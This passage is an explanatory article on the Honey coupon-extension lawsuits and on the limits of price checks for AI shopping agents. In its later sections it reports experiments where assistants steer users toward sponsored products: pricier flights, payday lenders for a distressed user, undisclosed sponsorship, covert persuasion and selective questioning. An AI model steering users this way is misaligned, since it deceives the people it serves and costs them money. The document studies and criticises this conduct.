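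PayPal has said much less in reply to this than to the creators. It has said that it disagrees with the claims in the lawsuits over Honey, and it did not respond to Black's request for comment on the British case. It is unclear whether PayPal denies that partner shops could keep better codes out, or thinks this was compatible with its advertising. Honey's wording has become more modest, and on its Firefox page it now offers to "find great deals" and to look for and apply coupons.

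Shops have legitimate reasons to remove some codes. PPC Land's *Honey collected minor data and leaked business codes without consent* reports that in a video of December 22, 2025, MegaLag accused Honey of leaking small businesses' private discount codes and of listing 146,000 shops without their consent. The leaked codes included discounts for employees, veterans, and friends and family, which Honey allegedly collected when someone entered them at a checkout. MegaLag argues that this pressured shops to become paying partners, since they would otherwise keep losing money on the codes.

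The result of a price check depends on which code the shop removed. Ordinary customers lost nothing if it was a staff discount, since they were never entitled to it. But if the shop blocked a 20% code that anyone could use, the counterfactual price was 20% lower than the price without a coupon, and a shopper who relied on Honey overpaid.

### One order, two coupons

Suppose a viewer follows a creator's link to a $100 backpack. The shop pays a 10% commission on whatever the buyer pays. Anyone can use a code for 20% off, but the shop has kept it out of Honey, which has only a 5% code. Shipping is free and there is no tax. The last column shows what the shop has left after the commission, before its own costs.

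| At the checkout | Shopper pays | Creator gets | Honey gets | Shop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coupon | $100.00 | $10.00 | $0 | $90.00 |
| Shopper types in the 5% code | $95.00 | $9.50 | $0 | $85.50 |
| Honey applies the 5% code | $95.00 | $0 | $9.50 | $85.50 |
| Shopper types in the 20% code | $80.00 | $8.00 | $0 | $72.00 |
| Honey applies the 20% code | $80.00 | $0 | $8.00 | $72.00 |

If Honey applies the 5% code, it can truthfully report a $5 saving from the shop's price. A check against that price would agree. But if nobody was selling the backpack for less than $80, the gap splits as follows:

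95 - 100 = (95 - 80) + (80 - 100)

-5 = 15 - 20

The shopper overpaid by $15. A price check can reveal this if the shopper finds the 20% code and confirms that it would have worked on the order.

A price check would not reveal that the creator lost the commission to Honey. The shopper pays $95 with the 5% code and the shop keeps $85.50, whoever gets the commission. To find out who received the other $9.50, someone would have to look at the cookie or the shop's commission records. If the shopper came to the shop's website without a creator's link, the shop also has reason to complain, because it pays Honey $9.50 for a sale on which it might have owed no commission.

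The table also shows that the shop gains more than Honey from hiding the better coupon. If the shopper uses the 5% code instead of the 20% code, the shop keeps $13.50 more and Honey earns only $1.50 more. Honey would lose money by hiding the 20% code if showing it led to at least 19% more completed orders. Its commission rate alone therefore gives it little reason to prefer bad coupons. It has a stronger reason to let shops choose the codes, because a shop that leaves the program pays Honey nothing.

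Honey may give the shopper some of its commission as cashback. At a rate of 1%, the shopper would get 95 cents on the $95 order, which would reduce the overpayment to $14.05.

### Lost users and network sanctions

MegaLag's first video about Honey appeared on December 22, 2024. According to PPC Land, Honey had been one of YouTube's biggest sponsors, paying for about 5,000 videos on 1,000 channels. Creators had therefore helped promote the tool they now accused of taking their income. Honey had more than 20 million Chrome users before the video, 14 million by July 2025 and 12 million at the end of that year. It will leave Firefox on December 30, 2026.

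In 2025 Google banned Chrome extensions from claiming commission without giving the user a benefit. According to MegaLag, Honey responded by turning on cashback at nearly all its partner shops. Close to 70% of the shops with cashback had a rate between 0.1% and 1%. On the $95 backpack, 0.1% cashback is less than ten cents, which might be enough to keep a $9.50 commission within the rules.

Three affiliate networks acted against Honey in January 2026:

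| Network | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Advertising | January 12 | Expelled Honey, cutting it off from about 2,000 shops |
| Impact.com | January 16 | Suspended its account and removed it from the marketplace where it could find new partners |
| Awin | January 21 | Suspended its payments and its access to new programs |

Awin and Impact.com said their own investigations found that Honey broke their policies. These findings are better evidence than a lawsuit's allegations, because the networks handle the commissions and have the records. But networks also earn money from the extensions they supervise. The creators' lawyers cite emails in which Rakuten flagged violations from July 2020 until at least May 2025, months before it took action. Rakuten readmitted Honey in May 2026, after Honey adopted open-source software for following the stand-down rules. MegaLag says all three networks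 have let Honey keep operating.

Honey's partner shops fell from roughly 35,000 in December 2024 to just over 28,000 in August 2026, according to tracking data that MegaLag presented. Apple was among those that left, and MegaLag says Apple had brought in more shopping traffic than Honey's 27,000 smallest partners combined.

The number of coupon codes also fell, from about 90,000 to 50,000. Codes collected from users dropped from about 29,000 to 3,000, and at least 10,000 of the remaining codes have expired. When Honey finds no coupon, a user therefore has less reason than before to assume that none exists. Some of the missing codes were private, though, so the drop overstates what ordinary shoppers lost.

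### Why the creators' claims survived

Judge Freeman dismissed the creators' lawsuit on November 21, 2025, but let them revise it. They had not quoted any terms from their contracts with shops, so the judge could not tell whether they "were in fact entitled to those commissions", Bloomberg Law reported. The Performance Marketing Association, a trade group for the affiliate industry, thought the judge was almost telling creators to sue the shops instead (*Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal*).

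The creators filed the new complaint in January, with contract terms and the test purchases. Under Dell's terms, for example, the commission goes to whoever supplied the last link the visitor used to reach its site. PayPal argued that the creators' IDs were just short strings of numbers or letters with no value of their own. Judge Freeman answered that one could describe paper money in a similar way, and let every claim go ahead on June 22, 2026.

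At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would break the law, so the ruling does not establish that Honey took anyone's commission. It does let the creators demand PayPal's internal records, which could settle much of the dispute. MegaLag says Honey logged each decision about standing down, along with the link the shopper had originally clicked. If PayPal kept those logs, the creators may be able to trace individual commissions instead of relying on a simulation.

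### Why the British shoppers lost

A week earlier, on June 15, another judge in the same court, Casey Pitts, had dismissed the British users' lawsuit for good. The users had sought Honey's commissions as restitution, the return of money that a defendant took from them. Pitts decided that they had received some benefit from their purchases and had not connected the commissions to their losses. Pitts also found Honey's commission agreements lawful, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses U.K. Citizens' Class Suit Over Deceptive Online Discount Finder* (2026).

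In the backpack example, if Honey takes the creator's commission, the creator loses $9.50 and Honey gains it. But the shopper who missed the 20% code loses $15, most of which stays with the shop. The shop pays Honey's $9.50, and Honey would have received $8 even if it had applied the better code. Giving the shopper Honey's commission would not cover the $15 loss.

In an earlier ruling, Pitts decided that the money the users called restitution was damages, or compensation for a loss, which the California law they relied on doesn't provide (Mealey's *U.K. Plaintiffs’ Restitution Claim For ‘Honey’ Discount Losses Dismissed* (2025)). They also couldn't get an order to make Honey change its behavior, because they hadn't alleged that they still used it or planned to.

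None of this settles whether Honey withheld better coupons. Like the customer who bought Aéropostale leggings, the British users may have been misled without suffering a loss that the law they sued under would compensate. On July 13 they gave notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Mealey's *U.K. Citizens Appeal Dismissal Of Class Suit Over Deceptive Online Discount Finder* (2026)).

The American shoppers' case, *White*, was still pending before Pitts in June. PayPal had tried to move it to private arbitration, relying on the terms users accept when they sign up. In February the court refused for 10 of the 12 named plaintiffs, largely because PayPal couldn't show that they had clearly agreed to those terms. To show what its sign-up pages looked like in some years, PayPal had only incomplete copies from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old websites.

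### Proving a missed saving

A shopper who finds a better code on another website the next day has a reason to be suspicious but not yet proof of a missed saving. They would need to show that:

- the code was valid when they placed the order;
- it worked for their account and everything in their basket, with no restriction to new customers, staff or full-price items;
- Honey did not apply it;
- the final total would have been lower, after any cashback and any other discount that the code would have replaced.

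The easiest way to show all four is to copy the creators' test. A researcher could put the same items in two baskets at the same moment, run Honey on one and enter the other code by hand in the second, then compare the totals just before payment. A shopper can do this before buying but usually can't reconstruct it afterward, because codes expire and shops rarely publish the expiry dates.

One such test shows a missed saving on one order. To estimate how much Honey's users lose in general, researchers would have to repeat it on a random sample of orders and, as with auto-buy's average saving, include every order in the average, even those with no better code. If they tested 200 orders and found a better code for 30, saving an extra $6 on average, the average missed saving would be 90 cents.

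Even a large sample would not prove that Honey withheld the codes on purpose. Honey might not have found them, or might have tried them while the shop's website was failing. To prove intent, the shoppers would need records showing that Honey had a code, that the shop asked for its removal, and that the code was open to the public. Someone who only wants to know whether they overpaid doesn't need to know why Honey didn't apply a code.

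### Capital One Shopping and AI assistants

Creators have brought similar lawsuits over other extensions, including those of Microsoft, Klarna and Rakuten. The lawsuit against Capital One, the bank that bought Paribus, went furthest before Honey's. Creators alleged that its extension, Capital One Shopping, replaced their IDs with its own. In June 2025 a federal judge in Virginia, Anthony Trenga, allowed claims to proceed, including computer fraud and unjust enrichment. The creators had quoted their contracts and made test purchases, and Freeman later compared the revised case against Honey to theirs. Capital One settled in September 2025 and denied liability, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

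Courts have disagreed on the computer fraud claims. In March 2026 a New York judge rejected them in a case against the coupon company RetailMeNot, because shoppers chose to download its extension and actively used it during the purchase. Freeman thought Honey's case was different because the extension allegedly replaced the ID even when a shopper was trying to dismiss it.

The closest documented case involving an AI shopping tool is Phia, an extension co-founded by Phoebe Gates. According to PPC Land, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Phia had taken credit for sales it didn't drive, with allegations that it replaced IDs and broke stand-down rules. The allegations concern commissions and don't show that Phia's users paid more. It is unclear whether any AI purchasing agent has limited the coupons it uses at a shop's request.

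An agent could do either of these things more easily than Honey. Honey needs the shopper to click a pop-up, but an agent opens the shop's pages itself and could use its own affiliate link every time. If the user found the product in a creator's video, the creator would lose the commission and the user would have no pop-up to notice. The user would also be less likely to try a code by hand, since they may never see the checkout.

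An agent's log could help with both problems if it recorded the link the agent used, the ID in the cookie before and after, every code the agent tried and the total each code produced. The IDs would show whether the agent had replaced a creator's ID. A user who later heard about the 20% discount could check the list of codes to see whether the shop had refused it or the agent had never tried it.

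## What price checks miss: product quality, sellers and terms

Even with a perfect benchmark, a price check shows only whether the user could have bought the same item on the same terms for less. An agent can pay the lowest price on record and still buy a poor product from an unreliable seller with no right to return it.

Suppose an agent buys a coffee machine for $180, the lowest price recorded for that model. The seller is little known, doesn't accept returns and offers no warranty. A well-established shop sells a better machine for $210, with free returns and a two-year warranty. The table adds the expected cost of each problem.

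| | Agent's purchase | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $180.00 | $210.00 |
| Never arrives, and the seller won't refund it (3% × $180) | $5.40 | $0 |
| User dislikes it and resells it at a loss (10% × $100) | $10.00 | $0 |
| Breaks within two years and needs replacing (12% × $180) | $21.60 | $0 |
| **Expected total** | **$217.00** | **$210.00** |

The $30 saving is an expected loss of $7, or about $4 after correcting for cases counted twice, such as a machine counted as both undelivered and broken. A price check finds no overpayment because nobody sold that machine on those terms for less, and it leaves the better machine out of the calculation.

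The user may not notice the problem either. There is a 77% chance that nothing goes wrong, in which case the user has a working coffee machine and has saved $30.

An agent might choose the cheaper machine by mistake, or because the seller pays the agent's provider. The second case is called steering, which means guiding a user toward what pays the intermediary and away from what suits the user. Researchers have tested how easily mistakes and steering can happen.

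### Choosing from a page of products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents chose one of eight products from a single page in a mock online shop. The listings were copied from Amazon and covered eight categories, from staplers to washing machines. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, with 500 arrangements per category. The agents ran on three models that newer ones have since replaced.

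From the agents' choices, the researchers estimated how much more a seller could charge, without losing sales, after gaining each of these advantages:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | About double | About double | 17% more |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% more | 65% more | 138% more |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | About a third more | 67% more | About a quarter more |
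| Twice as many reviews | 19% more | 37% more | 17% more |

If an agent would otherwise have picked a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" label lowered this to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Sellers may still gain from paying for ads, since ads usually come with a better position.

A price check would miss most of these effects. Suppose an agent buys a $50 lamp from the top row instead of an equally good $30 lamp from the bottom row. If nobody sells the $50 lamp for less, the measured overpayment is zero. To find the mistake, the user would have to compare two different lamps and decide they are equally good.

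The researchers also tested pages where one product was clearly the best choice. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one product had a slightly higher rating at the same price, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 28.7% of the time. A price check would catch the first error but not the second.

Sellers can also influence agents without changing a price. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one increased a mouse pad's share by 21.8 points.

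Telling the agents to ignore position didn't eliminate their position bias, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain list of data. The effects may not carry over to later models, though, since an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are less sensitive to position. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, whatever the hotels were like. More capable models, such as GPT-5.4, reliably chose based on price and quality.

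A single sentence in a listing can also let a seller charge more. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sales claim to one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With six of the claims and wordings they tested, models chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the strongest would have offset a price difference of about $21.

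Rewording a product's return rate was one of the most valuable changes, even though it added no information. Models preferred a product described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers to one described as returned by 1 out of 10. Other claims, such as "Recommended by audio experts", could be useful evidence if true, so an agent that pays more because of one isn't necessarily making a mistake. Most of the models in this experiment were old by 2026.

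### Accepting the first offer

Agents may also negotiate with sellers instead of choosing from a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated this with fictional customers and businesses. The customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about their services, and paid for one of the offers.

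The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit - price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a meal that costs $20 on average, so the value is $40. A restaurant that offers both for $18 gives a utility of $22, while one that charges $15 but has no outdoor seating gives -$15. A price check would favor the second restaurant by $3.

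This all-or-nothing scoring shows why an agent has to ask about more than price, though it is harsh, since most people would still get some value from a meal indoors. Agents using the leading companies' models did better than a rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right items, even though they had to find the businesses through an imperfect search tool.

The agents' main weakness was their tendency to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they did so between 60% and 100% of the time, and they almost never accepted the third offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models in the experiment, always took the first offer in some tests. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its service.

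A price check could reveal a cheaper offer that arrived later, but only if someone had recorded it. It would not reveal a later offer at the same price from a better restaurant.

More choices often made the results worse. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable ones.

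Some businesses in the simulation also claimed fake awards or invented reviews. These claims increased GPT-4o's payments to those businesses but had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an agent believes a fake award and pays the restaurant's normal price, a price check won't detect the deception.

### Assistants told to favor sponsored products

The agents in these experiments were trying to serve their users. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company asks its assistant to favor sponsors. They had 23 models act as a travel assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The models were asked, but not strictly required, to prioritize those airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one that cost about half as much.

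Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows results for some of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

A price check may find no overpayment if it covers only the ticket the user bought, because the airline charged everyone that fare. Comparing fares across every airline on the route makes the difference obvious.

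In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 suggested a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. When models made such a suggestion, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. The flight receipt wouldn't show that the recommendation was an ad.

The researchers also described a user in financial distress to an assistant with payday lenders among its sponsors. GPT-5.1 recommended one of these lenders 71% of the time. Comparing that lender's fees with another payday lender's might show that the user paid a normal price, but the loan could still harm the user.

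In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. With the same request, the rate for the OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero.

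Asking for a table is an easy precaution that probably works best when the sponsored product's disadvantage can be expressed as a number, such as a higher price. A table is less useful if nobody has measured the difference in quality, or if the assistant leaves out the best alternative.

Telling models to put the customer first was less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that such instructions made many models less likely to recommend sponsored flights. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended them more than 90% of the time when told to consider only the customer's interests.

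These experiments used fictional customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) instead studied 2,012 real people, who each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, so these books were no better or worse on average than the rest. Participants used either a search page or an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

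| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

A price check would have found nothing, because the assistant changed which book people picked, not what the book cost. Without the labels, fewer than a quarter of participants who talked to a persuasive assistant reported any bias.

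It is less clear how much this harmed them. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive assistant were about as likely to keep it as those who had used the search page. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Many people may have been happy with a book they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. An unsuitable insurance policy would cost them much more than an unwanted book.

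An assistant can steer a user toward a product without praising it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study assistants that ask only about a sponsored product's strengths. For example, if the sponsored laptop has a long battery life but is heavy, the assistant could ask how long the user needs the battery to last and never mention weight. The user answers honestly, and the assistant recommends the laptop that best fits the answer. Even a complete record of how it ranked the laptops might look fair, because the bias came from its choice of question.

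### Sponsored results in current assistants

Ads are already common in AI search and shopping. According to Maier and colleagues, Google brought ads to AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and expanded them to 11 more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year.

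Amazon began showing ads in its shopping assistant in 2024. It is unclear how much advertising affects what the assistant recommends outside the ads. Amazon can also influence a purchase by awarding the "Overall Pick" label, which had a large effect on agents in the mock shop, and by deciding which seller's offer gets the "Buy Now" button.

Even without ads, a shopping site can earn more from expensive products, as comparison sites do. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that shopping sites often charge sellers a percentage of the price. At 15%, a site earns $15 from a $100 blender and $21 from a $140 one. If the $140 blender costs the same everywhere, a price check won't show whether the user needed the more expensive model. The user can limit steering toward expensive products by giving the agent a maximum price.

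The experiments don't show how often any of these companies' assistants steer people. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier research used questions written by researchers and direct access to models rather than the apps consumers use. An ad in a separate, labeled box also differs from an instruction to favor a sponsor in the answer itself.

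Some general-purpose assistants may already behave more like advisers than salespeople. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that an assistant should be willing to show alternatives or tell a customer that nothing meets their needs, even if this makes it bad at selling. Merchants could use a separate sales agent that discloses its role. This would help users only if the adviser's provider doesn't depend on income from the merchants.

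### How a price check can redirect steering

If users check only prices, an intermediary that depends on sellers' payments has a reason to keep prices low and earn its money in some other way. Suppose an agent's provider can earn commission on three offers for a suitcase:

| Offer | Price | Worth to the user | User's gain | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good suitcase, cheaper shop | $100 | $130 | $30 | $4 |
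| Same suitcase, more expensive shop | $115 | $130 | $15 | $12 |
| Flimsy suitcase, lowest price anywhere | $95 | $105 | $10 | $9 |

Without a price check, the provider earns the most by choosing the $115 offer. A price check would show that the same suitcase costs $100 elsewhere, so the provider switches to the flimsy one, which passes the check. The check eliminates the $15 overpayment, but the user's gain drops from $15 to $10.

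If the flimsy suitcase were instead worth $120 to the user, their gain would rise from $15 to $25. In both cases the good suitcase for $100 would have been best for the user, but the provider has no reason to choose it. The same can happen with sellers and terms. A shop that refuses returns saves money on each sale and can use some of it to pay a higher commission without raising its price.

Sellers can also move charges from the price to the terms. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market in which AI models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 a day to provide. They made up the difference with a refueling fee and a pre-selected extra that customers had to cancel to avoid paying for, so a check of the daily rate alone would have made the rental look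 like a bargain.

The researchers then gave half the renters an assistant that could cancel the extra for them. On-time cancellations rose from 36% to 97% in preliminary tests. When sellers couldn't change their prices and fees, renters with assistants spent $13.70 less per day. When sellers could adapt, they cut the fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, and the saving shrank to $8.70.

Checking the daily rate would again have been misleading, because the rate rose while these renters' total spending fell. Part of their saving came from avoiding failed bookings, which sometimes left renters without assistants spending $120 on taxis. Comparing receipts for completed rentals would miss this saving.

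The researchers had expected people without assistants to pay more as sellers raised their rates, but found no clear increase. Real markets could differ, because the simulated renters read the fine print on 82.5% of days, while field research suggests that at most about 1% of people open such terms. Sellers might also make cancellation harder. When sellers required a phone call to cancel, only 13% of renters with assistants canceled in time.

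Agents' mistakes could eventually affect prices for everyone. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two theoretical effects of agents that don't perfectly reflect what their users want. First, an agent may buy the wrong things at current prices. Second, if many agents make the same mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The second effect disappears in a large market if the mistakes are independent and cancel out, but agents running on the same model may well share them.

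Suppose many agents overvalue the "Overall Pick" label, so a company whose headphones have the label raises their price from $100 to $130 at every shop. A price check will find no overpayment, because it can't detect a price rise across the whole market. But Hadfield and Koh also discuss a model in which agents' mistakes lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

### Adjusting prices for quality

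A price check can adjust for quality. If a benchmark product is better than the one the agent bought, the user can subtract the value of the difference from the benchmark's price before comparing the two. Economists estimate such values from market prices with a method called hedonic regression. Statistical agencies use it so that an improvement in computers, for example, isn't counted as a price increase.

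Suppose a shop sells four pairs of headphones that differ only in battery life and noise cancellation:

| Pair | Battery life | Noise cancellation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 hours | No | $60 |
| B | 30 hours | No | $70 |
| C | 20 hours | Yes | $100 |
| D | 30 hours | Yes | $110 |

Ten more hours of battery life add $10 to the price, and noise cancellation adds $40. The prices therefore follow a simple formula:

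price = $40 + ($1 × hours) + ($40 if it has noise cancellation)

Now suppose an agent pays $80 for a fifth pair, with 25 hours of battery life and no noise cancellation. The formula gives a price of $65 for a pair with those features, so the agent paid $15 more than such a pair would normally cost, even though it paid $20 less than the price of pair C. Real prices never fit a formula this neatly, so researchers use many products and find the values that fit best. They can include the seller's record and the right to return a product in the same way.

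This works better than comparing unadjusted prices, especially for standardized products such as memory cards, but less well when the data leave out important qualities. If companies that fit longer-lasting batteries also use stronger hinges, some of the $1 per hour is the price of the hinges. A flimsy pair with a 30-hour battery would then look like better value than it is.

Reviews can fill some of the gaps, but sellers can manipulate them. Suppose the formula adds $5 to a product's estimated value for every 0.1 stars in its rating. A seller who uses fake reviews to raise a rating from 4.2 to 4.6 adds $20 to that estimate. The agent may choose the product because of the rating, and the purchase will then pass the price check for the same reason.

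Market prices also don't show what a feature is worth to a particular person. If the agent buys pair C for $100, the price is exactly right after adjusting for features. But someone who only listens in a quiet room may have no use for noise cancellation, and would have been just as happy with pair A for $60.

An agent could use its own estimate of what quality is worth, but these estimates differ widely between models. Kireyev used the hotel choices to calculate how much each model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale. The calculation divides the weight a model gives to the review score by the weight it gives to price, then converts the result to dollars for a $250 room. The extra point was worth $107 a night to GPT-5.4, $500 to its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, and $1,071 to Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini.

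In one task, the models chose between a three-star hotel at $148 with a score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 picked the three-star hotel and Phi-4 Mini picked the four-star one. Across the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4's choices averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393. The dollar values changed with how Kireyev presented the hotels, but the models' order stayed the same.

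A check based on Phi-4 Mini's own values would rate its expensive hotel bookings as worth the money. Human travelers would probably disagree, since the models that responded to the hotels' features valued quality more highly than people do in earlier research. A fairer check would use values the user set before the purchase, such as $30 a night for each extra review point. The agent would need to keep those values from sellers, which may be difficult. Alavi and Nozari found that an agent's questions alone can reveal what its user would pay.
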